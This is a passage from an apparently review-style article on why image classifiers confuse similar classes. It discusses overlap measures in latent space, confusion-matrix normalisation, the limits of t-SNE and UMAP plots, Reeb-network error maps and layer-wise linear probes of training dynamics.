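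Using predicted classes is also somewhat circular. In the invented confusion matrix for cats, dogs and trucks, 17 of the 106 pictures predicted to be dogs were cats. The tool would include their activations in the dog average, which would probably make cats and dogs look more alike. A small distance may therefore partly result from the errors. This doesn't matter to a customer who only wants to find confused pairs, but it weakens the evidence that similarity causes the confusion.

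In *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier*, Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon (2020) used true classes instead. They took a network trained on 64 ImageNet classes and tested it on 20 it had never seen, so the embeddings of those 20 couldn't have collapsed during training. In each task, a linear classifier learned five of the new classes from five pictures of each. Its accuracy ranged from 56% to 98%, and depended more on the choice of classes than on the choice of example pictures.

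To score the overlap of two classes, they linked the most similar pictures from both into a graph. An algorithm called Louvain then divided the graph into communities, which are groups with many links inside them and few between them. If a share $p$ of a community belongs to one class, its entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) .$$

A community's entropy is 0 if it is pure, 0.47 if it contains nine cats and one dog, and 1 if it is an even mixture of the two. The overlap score is the average entropy, weighted by community size. A class split into several pure groups therefore scores 0, which avoids the silhouette score's problem with such classes.

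Bontonou and colleagues added up the pair scores for the five classes in each task and compared the total with the classifier's error. Over 10,000 tasks, the correlation was 0.84. All the tasks drew on the same 20 classes, and so on the same 190 pair scores, so this is much weaker evidence than 10,000 independent tests would be. The error was also measured over all five classes together. The pair scores probably have some relation to errors on individual pairs, but a high total doesn't show which pair caused the errors.

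Scores for the same 190 pairs from a second network, which had a different design but was trained on the same 64 classes, had a correlation of 0.93 with the first network's scores. Mammals overlapped with one another in both networks, so the overlap seems to depend more on the classes than on the details of the network. Vases overlapped with both mixing bowls and cuirasses (breastplates), but bowls and cuirasses were not very similar to each other. Grouping classes into clusters would hide this, so it makes sense to keep a separate score for each pair.

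### Where overlap and error disagree

Two classes can be close together in the latent space without the network confusing them. In *Test-Time Mixup Augmentation for Data and Class-Specific Uncertainty Estimation*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish closeness from confusion in photographs of skin lesions. They measured the average distance between a test picture's embedding and those of training pictures from a given class, and compared it with an uncertainty measure based on blending pictures.

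For example, to calculate the uncertainty of a suspected melanoma with respect to moles, they blended its picture with each of 30 training pictures of moles. The network predicted a mixture of labels for each blend. They subtracted the mole's known share from the prediction and recorded the most likely label for what remained. The uncertainty is 0 if all 30 labels agree, and it grows as they spread over several classes. Lee and colleagues expected uncertainty to be high for confused classes and low for close but well-separated ones, although the distance would be small in both cases.

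The results partly matched this expectation. For actinic keratosis, a precancerous lesion, three of the other six diseases had a small distance and high uncertainty, and those three also overlapped with it in a t-SNE plot. Melanomas and moles lay near it in the plot without overlapping. They had low uncertainty, as expected, but their distances were relatively large. In this example, distance alone was enough to separate the overlapping classes from those that were only nearby, which the new measure was meant to do.

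The evidence is limited. The validation set had 193 pictures, only eight of them of actinic keratosis. Lee and colleagues also judged confusion by looking at the plot of the embeddings instead of counting errors between the diseases, so they mainly compared different descriptions of the same latent space.

Counting errors matters because a plot with little overlap between classes is poor evidence that a network doesn't confuse them. On CIFAR-100, their t-SNE plot had almost no overlap, so they treated the dataset as a case of similarity without confusion, but the network's accuracy on the test pictures was only 74.9%. The plot included training pictures, which tend to cluster tightly by class, and t-SNE can distort distances.

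A more striking disagreement comes from a system for recognising everyday products, intended especially for people with visual impairments. *Few-shot target-driven instance detection based on open-vocabulary object detection models* (Crulis, Serres and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is built on CLIP, a model whose image and text embeddings share one latent space. A user photographs an object a few times, and CLIP turns the photographs into an embedding. An object detector, YOLO-World, then searches new pictures for a match. YOLO-World normally receives embeddings of words and wasn't trained for this use.

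With 19 objects, the best version was right 23.7% of the time, against 5.3% for random guessing. Some of its errors fit the overlap account well, such as almost always labelling the hand sanitizer as hand soap, which looks extremely similar. But it also labelled many unrelated objects as a can of chicken soup, in some cases more often than it gave the correct label. In a two-dimensional plot, the soup can's embeddings were close to those of a can of mandarins but didn't overlap much with the other classes.

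Crulis and colleagues suspected that the problem came from giving image embeddings to a detector trained on text embeddings. They adjusted the image embeddings to have the same mean and covariance as text embeddings, which raised the best accuracy to 26.2%. The gain was modest, so the mismatch is probably not the whole explanation. The detector also processes the embeddings further before making a decision, and the classes might overlap more at that later stage.

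Whatever the cause in this case, a classifier can mislabel pictures from other classes as one class even when their embeddings don't overlap. In a standard classifier, raising the constant $b_{truck}$ increases the truck score of every picture. If it rises far enough, the network will label cats and dogs as trucks, even though the embeddings haven't changed.

*When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes a similar effect in CLIP. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with an embedding of each class name, but image and text embeddings tend to occupy different parts of the latent space. Closing this gap changes the scores of some classes more than others. Suppose a dog picture scores 5 for dog and 3 for truck, and the correction adds 0.5 to the dog score and 3 to the truck score. The prediction changes to truck, which now scores 6 to dog's 5.5. In the paper, these shifts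 predicted which classes would be predicted too often. The average distance between images and text was less useful, because accuracy depends on the difference between the true class's score and the other classes' scores.

### Recent tests on class pairs

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 compare overlap with confusion pair by pair. The closest is in *On the Normalization of Confusion Matrices* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), which first separates the similarity of two classes from a general tendency to predict one of them too often. It does this by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the confusion matrix until each adds up to 1. In the earlier example, leaving out the trucks and rescaling the rest turns the confusion rates of 17% and 11% between cats and dogs into about 14% each. For a class like the soup can, which the classifier wrongly predicts for images of many other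 classes, the rescaling would shrink the values in its column.

To test this, they trained copies of the same network on balanced and unbalanced data. Rescaling brought the confusion matrix from the unbalanced data closer to the balanced one than the usual ways of normalising did. This held for all four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and for all five levels of imbalance, with 30 random seeds each, although rescaling worked less well as the imbalance grew. Rescaling is therefore a sensible step before comparing confusion with a symmetric measure such as the overlap integral.

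Erbani and colleagues then compared normalised confusion matrices with overlap in the latent space. They reduced the embeddings to fewer dimensions, divided the space into cells, and counted the true cats and the *predicted* dogs in each cell. The overlap is the sum of the smaller count from every cell. It clearly matched the confusion matrix when they normalised only the rows, and matched the fully rescaled matrix less well.

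Much of this agreement follows from how the overlap is calculated. A cat that the network labels as a dog counts as both a true cat and a predicted dog in the same cell. Before any reweighting, the overlap is therefore at least the number of cats labelled as dogs. If the cells were so small that each held a single picture, the overlap would equal that number, even if the network made its errors at random. Comparing true cats with true dogs would avoid this problem, especially if the overlap and the errors were measured on different sets of held-out pictures.

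## Can a map of the latent space show where a classifier fails?

A map of the latent space might show a developer which cats lie among the dogs and what those pictures have in common, which knowing that the two classes overlap doesn't reveal. Papers on image classifiers often include such a map, usually a scatter plot with one dot per picture, coloured by class. Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner (2022) suggest in *Concept splatters* that these plots are most often used to show that a network has learned to distinguish the classes. Success is judged by whether the colours form separate patches, and patches that run together count as confusion.

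In their own example, the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) formed only four clusters, one of which mixed T-shirts, shirts and pullovers. A simple two-layer network would plausibly confuse these three classes. However, classes that are separate in the latent space can overlap in the plot, and classes that overlap in the latent space can look separate.

### What a flat plot preserves

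Most of these plots come from t-SNE or a similar method, UMAP. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) divides both methods into two phases. The first phase builds a graph that links each embedding to its near neighbours and weights each link by the probability that the two are neighbours. The second gives each embedding a dot in the plane and moves the dots. Linked dots attract each other, while dots without a strong link repel each other if they come too close.

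t-SNE moves the dots so as to reduce

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} ,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the similarity of two embeddings and $q_{ij}$ the similarity of their dots, each scaled to add up to 1 over all pairs. Consider a pair of close neighbours with $p = 0.1$ whose dots are far apart, with $q = 0.01$. This pair adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with the values swapped, which are strangers drawn side by side, subtracts 0.02. Drawing strangers together costs something only indirectly, because it leaves less similarity for the other pairs. t-SNE therefore tries much harder to keep neighbours together than to keep strangers apart.

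UMAP starts from a similar graph. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster, concludes that the main difference between the methods is how UMAP places the dots.

*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) reports that both methods are good at showing clusters that really exist. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats a long-standing warning that the distance between two clusters in the plot doesn't reflect their distance in the original space. This warning applies to people who look for confused pairs by checking which clusters are next to each other.

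Some distortion is unavoidable in a flat plot of a latent space. Suppose a network has reached complete neural collapse on ten classes, so that all ten class means are the same distance apart. At most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another, so some pairs of classes will be closer together than others in any flat plot. Those pairs would look more similar than the rest, even though all pairs are equally far apart in the latent space.

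*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE plot doesn't always show how strongly the data cluster or how extreme the outliers are. An image far from all the training data could therefore appear at the edge of an ordinary cluster. The paper also describes earlier work in which t-SNE failed to show the clusters in well-clustered real datasets, even with reasonable tuning.

In *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, Draganov and Dohn (2024) found that UMAP produced much the same picture of a flat sheet of points before and after they added a line of points sticking out of it. But when they added 10 or 20 points to the surface of a rolled-up sheet, the pictures differed a great deal, even though the sheet's shape was unchanged.

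They also tested whether people can recognise a bad network from its plot. They trained VGG11, a standard image network, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and used t-SNE and UMAP to plot its last convolutional layer at four moments during training. Accuracy was above 90% at three of them and 72% at the other. They showed the plots to colleagues, who picked out the least accurate network about half the time.

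Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so the plots did contain some information. The test was informal, and Draganov and Dohn don't give the number of participants. Still, a gap of almost 20 percentage points is far larger than most differences people try to read from such plots. Draganov and Dohn also list 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP plots to check what a network has learned.

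Warnings don't seem to have changed this practice much. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and found that people often use the plots to study relationships between clusters. They attribute this misuse mainly to limited knowledge of the methods and consider earlier attempts to prevent it ineffective.

### Checking a plot against its neighbour graph

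Because the neighbour graph exists before the plot does, it is possible to examine it directly. Van der Hoorn and colleagues propose two measures for this. The first is precision, the share of a point's link weight that goes to its own class:

$$\text{precision}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \text{ in the same class}} w_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

If a cat has links of weight 0.9 and 0.6 to other cats and one of weight 0.5 to a dog, its precision is 0.75. This measure is similar to the neighbour purity described earlier, but it uses weights and doesn't correct for chance.

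The second measure, recall, compares the number of classmates a point links to with the number it misses. In the strict version, every classmate without a direct link counts as missed. In the lenient version, a classmate counts as missed only if no chain of links within the class leads to it. A point with links to two of its four classmates has a strict recall of 0.5. Its lenient recall is 1 if chains of links within the class connect those two to the others.

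Van der Hoorn and colleagues demonstrated the measures on three well-separated clusters of 50 points, varying t-SNE's perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours it considers. At a perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and the plot broke each class into many small pieces. At 68, precision and both kinds of recall were 1, and the plot showed three clean clusters. At 149, precision fell to 0.37, so most of the link weight ran between classes. The data were the same throughout, so anyone who saw only the first or last plot would have misunderstood them.

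The measures can also reveal errors in how the method places the dots. In a dataset of 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain, UMAP split one of the eight classes into two parts, with another class between them. However, the class had very high recall, which meant that its points formed a single connected group in the graph, and a second run with the same settings drew it in one piece. The split was therefore an artefact, although lower precision at some points showed that the two classes were close.

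Missing clusters can also reflect the data itself. Van der Hoorn and colleagues examined 735 recordings of human activity with six class labels. In one class, 97% of the link weight stayed within the class, but two others mixed with each other, and so did the remaining three. The recordings therefore formed about three clusters instead of six. A single class can also form several clusters. In *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019), one class appeared as two dense regions with t-SNE and three with PCA, a simpler method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

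As earlier examples showed, a classifier need not make errors in either case. Van der Hoorn and colleagues compared their measures with other measures of plots, not with a classifier's errors. Their work makes it easier to tell whether the mixing in a plot is also present in the graph, but not whether the mixing leads to errors.

They also use the labels to choose a perplexity that gives high precision and recall. This is reasonable for drawing a clear plot, but it means the plot isn't independent evidence that the classes are well separated.

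A map that uses colour to mark classes is also hard to read when there are many of them. Grossmann and colleagues note that people struggle to distinguish more than about twelve colours, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

### Building a Reeb network

Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022), in *Topological structure of complex predictions*, developed a different kind of map, which they call a *Reeb network*. Each node is a small group of inputs with similar predictions, and links show which groups are next to each other. The method takes the network's class probabilities into account from the start, and doesn't have to squeeze the latent space into two dimensions before analysing it. It works as follows:

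1. **Link neighbours.** Build a graph of the inputs. For pictures, Liu and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 128 dimensions with PCA, then linked each one to its five nearest neighbours.
2. **Smooth the predictions.** Put the class probabilities in a table $P$, with a row for each picture and a column for each class. Then repeat this step five or ten times, starting from $P^{(0)} = P$:

$$P^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha D^{-1} A P^{(t)}$$

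Here $A$ records the links and $D$ the number of links each picture has, so $D^{-1}A$ averages over a picture's neighbours. Liu and colleagues always set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If a picture has a cat probability of 0.9 and its neighbours average 0.3, the first step changes it to 0.6. Afterwards, each column is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

3. **Split.** Take a connected group of pictures and find the class whose smoothed probability varies most within it. Cut that range in half, and extend the lower half slightly so that the halves overlap. With an overlap of 10%, a cat probability that ranges from 0 to 1 gives one half from 0 to 0.55 and another from 0.5 to 1. A picture at 0.52 belongs to both. Within each half, every set of pictures that is still connected becomes a new group. Keep splitting until the groups are small enough or their probabilities hardly vary.
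4. **Merge tiny groups.** Join any group of five or fewer pictures to the closest group it has a link to. The distance between two pictures is the largest difference between their smoothed probabilities for any class.
5. **Link the groups.** Connect two groups if they share a picture. If this leaves an isolated cluster of five or fewer groups, connect it to its closest neighbour too.

The method adapts an older algorithm called Mapper, which bins pictures by all their class probabilities at once. With ten classes and ten bins for each, there are ten billion possible combinations, so most pictures share a combination with few others. When Liu and colleagues tried Mapper on ten ImageNet classes, about 28% of the pictures landed in very small fragments or counted as noise. The method avoids this by splitting on one class at a time.

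The finished map shows each group as a small pie chart of its predicted classes. If a chart is half cat and half dog, predictions in that region are mixed, and a developer can open the group to look at the pictures. But mixed predictions alone are a poor guide to errors, as the ten-neighbour examples at the start showed.

### Estimating errors from nearby labels

Liu and colleagues therefore bring in the true labels of the training data. They first convert the Reeb network back into a graph of individual pictures, keeping the original links inside each group and the extra links from the last step. Each training picture starts with a 1 for its true class, and every other entry is 0. The labels then spread over the graph in 10 or 20 steps, using the same kind of averaging as before. Finally, they rescale each picture's values to add up to 1 and calculate

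$$\text{estimated error} = 1 - \text{the value for the predicted class}.$$

Suppose an unlabelled picture has links to three training pictures, two of cats and one of a truck. After one step, its values are 0.33 for cat and 0.17 for truck, which rescale to 0.67 and 0.33. The estimated error is 0.67 if the network predicted truck and 0.33 if it predicted cat.

One test of such an estimate is how well it ranks wrong predictions above right ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher estimated error than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. If two wrong predictions have estimates of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six wrong-right pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC is 0.83. Random estimates would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

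Liu and colleagues first tested the estimate on 1,000 artificial points along a noisy spiral, divided into three classes. They trained a graph neural network, which classifies points using their links, on 10% of the points. Some links jumped between neighbouring turns of the spiral and caused errors. The estimate had an AUC of 0.95, meaning it put 5% of the pairs in the wrong order. The model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability of the predicted class, had an AUC of 0.87 and put 13% in the wrong order.

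Their other test against true errors used a model that predicted which of 23,376 recorded variants of the gene BRCA1 are harmful, with half of the variants as training data. The error estimate identified the model's wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.90, against 0.66 for model uncertainty. Because there were only two classes, they could also reverse any prediction whose estimated error exceeded the model's confidence in it. This raised test accuracy from 78% to 86% without retraining. The abstract of the 2023 journal version of *Topological structure of complex predictions* highlights this study and describes the error estimate as more accurate than model uncertainty.

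These results show that nearby labels contain information missing from the model's confidence. They don't show how much the Reeb network contributes, because one could also spread the labels over the original neighbour graph. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other methods can give similar error estimates, but argue that theirs has the advantage of a map where people can see the reason for each estimate.

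The estimate should also fail for some of the most worrying errors. For the truck whose embedding lies deep among the cats, the network predicts cat and all the nearby training labels are cat, so the estimated error is close to 0. Neural collapse could make this more common in image classifiers, because the training embeddings that supply the labels form tighter, purer clusters than the test embeddings. Spreading labels from held-out pictures would give a fairer estimate where enough are available.

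### What the maps revealed

The case studies better illustrate what the map adds to a confusion matrix. In one, a graph neural network sorted 39,747 Amazon products into ten categories, using reviews and records of which products customers bought or viewed together. The map showed routers mixed with networking products, and data storage mixed with computer components.

A confusion matrix could have identified both pairs, but the map also showed which products were involved. The mixed groups of networking products contained many modems and wireless access points, while a purer group was mostly network adapters and hubs. Internal drives mixed with computer components, but external drives mostly didn't. Much of the confusion came from the categories themselves, since a router is a networking product and an internal drive is a computer component. Liu and colleagues found the same mixing with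 a second, more advanced model and concluded that better algorithms were unlikely to help much.

The second case used Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on it and mapped all 13,394 pictures. They found seven pictures of cars labelled "cassette player" among the groups of petrol pumps. They suspect these pictures came from sales listings that mentioned a cassette player.

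They then retrained the last layer 100 times and made a new map each time. On average, the network's prediction disagreed with the label for only 1.3 of the seven pictures, so someone who checked only the errors would have missed most of them. All seven appeared close together and next to pictures of another class on 74 of the 100 maps, and at least four did on every map. None of 10,000 random groups of seven pictures met the same criteria.

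This is good evidence that the map consistently shows something that a list of errors doesn't. But Liu and colleagues chose the criteria after finding the pictures, and the test doesn't measure how many harmless groups a person would have to examine before reaching a faulty one.

The study of chest X-rays does give some idea of the false alarms. Software had extracted the labels for 112,120 X-rays from written reports, so many labels were likely to be wrong. Experienced radiologists had relabelled 810 of the test images, which showed that 222 of the original labels were wrong about whether the X-ray was normal. Liu and colleagues suspected a label when the estimated error didn't fit it, for example when the estimate was 0.1 but the prediction disagreed with the label.

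This method flagged 265 images, of which 138 had the wrong label, compared with about 73 in a random selection of the same size. Nearly half its warnings were false, and it missed another 84 wrong labels. Its AUC was 0.75, against 0.60 for a simpler method that uses the model's confidence in the given label. The share of correct warnings varied across the map. In the part that Liu and colleagues chose as an illustration, 14 of 17 warnings were correct, but in two small parts none were.

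The largest maps covered all of ImageNet, about 1.3 million pictures, and compared two networks at a time. The links came from the better network's embeddings, and the splitting used both networks' class probabilities, 2,000 in total. Comparing AlexNet with ResNet-50 took 7.24 hours on a large server.

These maps showed where one network improved on the other within a single class. AlexNet recognised screwdrivers reliably only when both the handle and the tip were clearly visible, while ResNet-50 needed only one of them. ResNet-50 often predicted "chain" for pictures of hooks that also contained a chain, and it had more trouble with hooks than VOLO, a network with about 87% accuracy on ImageNet. On desktop computers, ResNet-50 and VOLO had similar accuracy but made different mistakes, often on pictures that also showed a desk and a monitor. Accuracy figures for each class would not show these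 details. All three networks date from 2021 or earlier, so their particular weaknesses are of historical interest, but the same comparison would work for any two classifiers that supply embeddings and class probabilities.

### Tuning, inspection and missing comparisons

The method has eight parameters: the group size at which splitting stops, the smallest variation worth splitting, the overlap, two minimum sizes, the strength and number of the smoothing steps, and the measure of distance. Liu and colleagues consider the group size and the overlap the most important. They suggest a group size of 5% of the smallest class, which would be about 27 for the Amazon products and 62 for Imagenette, but they used 100 for Amazon and 25 for Imagenette. The main findings on Amazon held when these two parameters varied, with the same categories mixing at group sizes from 100 to 200 and at overlaps from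 0.5% to 1.5%.

They recommend tuning the map by starting with large groups and a large overlap, then reducing them if parts of the map are too big to read or if different classes are clearly mixed. How mixed the classes look in the final map therefore depends partly on when the person stops tuning. This matters little to someone looking for odd groups of pictures, but it makes the map unsuitable for measuring whether a new training method has reduced the overlap between two classes, unless the tuning is fixed in advance.

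People also have to find the interesting places in the map themselves. The map that compared AlexNet and ResNet-50 had 63,239 groups in 3,395 separate parts. Each part had at most 169 groups, which is small enough to draw, but nobody is likely to look at all the parts. Sorting the groups by estimated error is an obvious way to start. Liu and colleagues describe choosing parameters and automatically detecting interesting structures as open problems.

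The evidence for image classifiers is weaker than Gleich's advice implies. In *The mind's eye of a neural network system*, an article from Purdue University, Gleich recommends the tool for any high-stakes decision or image prediction task. But Liu and colleagues report no AUC for an image classifier's estimated errors against its true errors, and they didn't test whether people find more faults with a map than with a confusion matrix and a folder of misclassified pictures. Calculating the AUC would be quick, since the method processes all of Imagenette in about a minute.

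## At which layer, and when in training, do similar classes separate?

A network computes a new list of numbers for a picture at every layer, but a confusion matrix records only the final prediction. Suppose two networks each label 17% of cats as dogs. One doesn't separate cats from dogs at any layer, while the other separates them halfway through and then mixes them again near the end. Both could have the same confusion matrix, even though a developer would need to fix different parts of them.

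The matrix also leaves out information, as Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*. It counts only the class with the highest score, so it doesn't show when the true class came a close second. With many classes, most of its cells are empty. ImageNet, for example, has a million combinations of true and predicted class but only 50,000 validation pictures. If a classifier makes no errors, the matrix doesn't show which classes the classifier barely separated.

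### Reading a single layer

A *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio described in 2016, is a simple classifier trained on the output of one layer while the network's own weights stay fixed. If $h^{(k)}(x)$ is the output of layer $k$ for picture $x$, the probe calculates

$$z^{(k)} = \text{softmax}\big(W^{(k)} h^{(k)}(x) + b^{(k)}\big) .$$

The probe does the same calculation as the network's last step, but with weights and constants fitted to layer $k$. Running the probe on new pictures gives a confusion matrix for that layer.

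A successful probe shows that a flat boundary could separate two classes at that layer, but not that the network uses this separation. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog, but the next layer gives that neuron a weight of zero. A probe on the neuron's layer would be right every time, while the network's own predictions might be no better than chance. To test whether a network uses some information, one has to change that information and check whether the predictions change.

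A probe can also miss information that the network uses. If the cat embeddings form a ring around the dog embeddings, a linear probe can't separate them, but later layers might rearrange the embeddings so that a flat boundary can.

Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) used probes to build GRAPHIC, a method they published in January 2026 in *The Confusion is Real*. Their probes minimise

$$\lambda\, L(z, y) + (1-\lambda)\, L(z, \tilde{y}) ,$$

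where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ the true label and $\tilde{y}$ the network's own prediction. They mostly used the two extremes. With $\lambda = 1$, the probe learns the true labels, and its accuracy shows how well a linear step can separate the classes. With $\lambda = 0$, it learns to copy the network's current predictions, including the wrong ones.

Early in the training of a ResNet-50, the true-label probes were more accurate than the network itself, so its layers already separated classes that its last step still confused. The gap in accuracy closed as training continued. By the end, probes on the third and fourth of its four blocks were almost equally accurate, so the last block added very little linear separation.

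Fröhlich and colleagues prefer the predicted-label probes for studying what the network has learned. This makes sense at the last layer, where the probe's accuracy matched the network's. Results at earlier layers are harder to interpret because, if the probe labels a cat as a dog, the network may have made the same mistake, or the probe may have failed to reproduce a correct prediction.

### From confusion matrices to graphs

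Fröhlich and colleagues studied two networks, a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer called EffVit, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 for 71 epochs, or passes through the training data. EffVit trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 and, separately, for 341 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The researchers probed the ResNet-50 every five epochs and EffVit every ten.

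Each probe was trained on 80% of the training images, and the confusion matrices were computed from the other 20% and the validation images. The network, unlike the probe, had been trained on that 20%, and embeddings of training images can be much better separated than embeddings of new ones. By the end of training on CIFAR-100, the transformer classified almost 100% of that 20% correctly, leaving so few errors that the results were hard to interpret.

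To turn a matrix into a *confusion graph*, Fröhlich and colleagues delete the correct predictions and draw an arrow from each true class to each class the probe wrongly predicts. The weight of the arrow is the rate of confusion. Here is an invented example with four classes:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck | Predicted bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 16% | 1% | 1% |
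| Dog | 12% | – | 1% | 1% |
| Truck | 1% | 1% | – | 8% |
| Bus | 1% | 1% | 4% | – |

The rates add up to 48, and 40 of that, a share of 0.83, is confusion within the animals or within the vehicles. Animals account for 32 of the 48 as true classes and 32 as predicted classes, so confusions assigned at random with the same totals would put $(32/48)^2 = 0.44$ of the confusion within the animals. For vehicles the figure is $(16/48)^2 = 0.11$, so the total share expected by chance is 0.56.

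*Modularity* is the actual share minus the expected share, here 0.28. In general,

$$Q = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} \left( C_{ij} - \frac{d_i^{out}\, d_j^{in}}{t} \right) ,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the rate at which class $i$ is mistaken for class $j$, $d^{out}$ and $d^{in}$ are the total weights of the arrows leaving and entering a class, and $t$ is the total weight of all arrows. An algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest modularity. In the example it would choose animals and vehicles. Putting cats with trucks and dogs with buses would give −0.40.

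*Assortativity* tests a grouping that someone has chosen in advance. It divides the same kind of difference by its largest possible value:

$$r = \frac{\sum_g E_{gg} - \sum_g a_g b_g}{1 - \sum_g a_g b_g}$$

Here $E_{gh}$ is the share of confusion from group $g$ to group $h$, and $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the row and column sums of $E$. GRAPHIC calculates these shares from the average rate per pair of classes, so that large groups don't dominate. The two groups in the example are the same size, and the assortativity is $0.28/0.44$, or about 0.63.

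Neither statistic measures how often a classifier is wrong, because dividing every rate in the table by ten would leave both unchanged. In the transformer, for example, modularity on the training pictures became high late in training, when there were almost no errors left to group.

### Broad groups come first

After one epoch, the ResNet-50 classified only 3% of images correctly, and many of its wrong predictions were computer keyboard, sea or possum. Fröhlich and colleagues then retrained it from the same initial weights with the images in a different order. This time, many of the wrong predictions were computer keyboard, road or bear. The order of the data therefore affects which classes are wrongly predicted often early in training, although a single reordering can't show how large the effect usually is.

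These early favourites didn't last. By epoch 26, when accuracy had reached 55%, the graph had recognisable groups of people, trees and animals, but still many arrows between them. By epoch 71, when accuracy was 70%, there were more groups and fewer arrows between them. Even at the end of training, earlier layers had more confusion and less distinct groups than the last layer.

The groups didn't closely match the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which divide mammals among several categories, partly by size. Assortativity stayed fairly low for the superclasses but was already fairly high after one epoch for a simple division into natural and man-made things. Random groups of the same sizes had an assortativity near zero, so group size doesn't explain the result.

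*Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2018) examined AlexNet's errors on ImageNet and found a similar order. Most confusion stayed within three broad groups: organisms, artifacts and food. The network separated these groups early in training and improved on finer groups later. Linear classifiers on its early layers could also separate the broad groups, while deeper layers separated increasingly fine ones. The study then built this order into training by making selected layers classify broad groups.

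*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) argues that the early layers of many larger modern networks only extract basic features, such as edges and textures, for later layers to use. The probe results are compatible with this and don't show that early layers classify, because fur and straight edges may be enough to distinguish most animals from most vehicles, however the network later uses them.

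### Errors that are easier to find in earlier layers

The flatfish class is the best argument for probing more than the last layer. At the second block of the fully trained ResNet-50, flatfish was in the same group as the human classes, with a strong arrow from flatfish to man but no similarly strong arrow from man to flatfish. Many of the flatfish pictures show anglers holding their catch. At the last layer, the arrow was weak and flatfish was no longer in the human group, so someone looking only at the final graph could easily have missed the connection.

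Earlier researchers had already noticed the anglers, but Fröhlich and colleagues point out that Confusion Graph, a 2017 method that uses only the final layer and removes weak links, missed the connection on the same dataset. The method also ignores the direction of confusion, which makes one-way errors harder to see.

Direction mattered for trees as well. The ResNet-50 labelled maples as oaks more often than the reverse. Maples in CIFAR-100 often have red or yellow autumn leaves, while most oaks are green, so Fröhlich and colleagues suspected that the network relied on colour. They recoloured ten pictures by hand:

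- **Three autumn maples, changed to green:** the network labelled two of them as oaks and one as a willow.
- **Two green maples, changed to autumn colours:** one changed from oak to maple. The network had already labelled the other correctly, and its maple probability rose from 14.6% to 15.7%.
- **Five oaks:** the maple probability rose for all five, and two of the predictions changed to maple.

All ten results fit the suspicion, and they are better evidence than the graph alone because the experiment changed the suspected cause. But ten hand-edited pictures can't show how much of the confusion between maples and oaks comes from colour.

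Otters and girls were among each network's five most frequently misclassified classes, and motorcycles, roads and sunflowers were among each network's five easiest. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the pictures or their labels.

### Separation that fades during training

In the ResNet-50, the accuracy of true-label probes rose during training and then levelled off. In the transformer, it rose at first for every layer tested, then fell in the early layers while it kept rising in the later ones. Fröhlich and colleagues saw the same pattern in versions with 12, 8 and 4 layers on CIFAR-100, and with 12 layers on Tiny ImageNet.

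They suggest that transformers may learn differently because they have to learn from the data that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together, whereas this is built into convolutional networks. The experiment doesn't isolate that explanation, because the transformer also trained on CIFAR-100 for about 14 times as many epochs as the ResNet-50, with a different optimiser and batch size.

Despite the fall, the early layers must have kept the information that distinguishes the classes, in a form that the linear probe couldn't use. Later layers separated the classes better, and they work only with what earlier layers pass on.

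### People confuse some of the same classes

The ResNet-50 often confused man, woman, boy, girl and baby. To check whether people do the same, Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 participants, aged 21 to 66, to label validation pictures from these five classes. Everyone completed the same five questionnaires of 100 questions each. A third of the pictures were duplicates, included to test whether people would give the same answer twice.

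The participants made fewer errors than the network, but the pattern was similar, with much of the confusion among boys, girls and babies. The network confused women and girls in both directions, while the participants often labelled girls as women but much less often labelled women as girls. The comparison isn't exact, because the network had 100 classes to choose from.

People also labeled 17% of the duplicate pictures differently the second time, although they reported at most two accidental answers per 100 pictures. For one picture of a boy, 42% chose the right label the first time and 61% the second, and 71% changed their answer. For one picture of a girl, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to 23%. Some of these pictures don't contain enough information for a reliable label, or the boundary between the classes is unclear, as it is between a baby and a young boy.

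### Tracing confusion without probes

A confusion graph treats each class as a single node, so it can't show that only some members of a class cause trouble. ChannelExplorer looks at individual pictures instead. It summarises each channel of a layer, meaning one of the feature maps the layer computes, by how strongly it responds to a picture. For each picture it then keeps the set $S$ of the most active channels, and compares two pictures by their Jaccard similarity:

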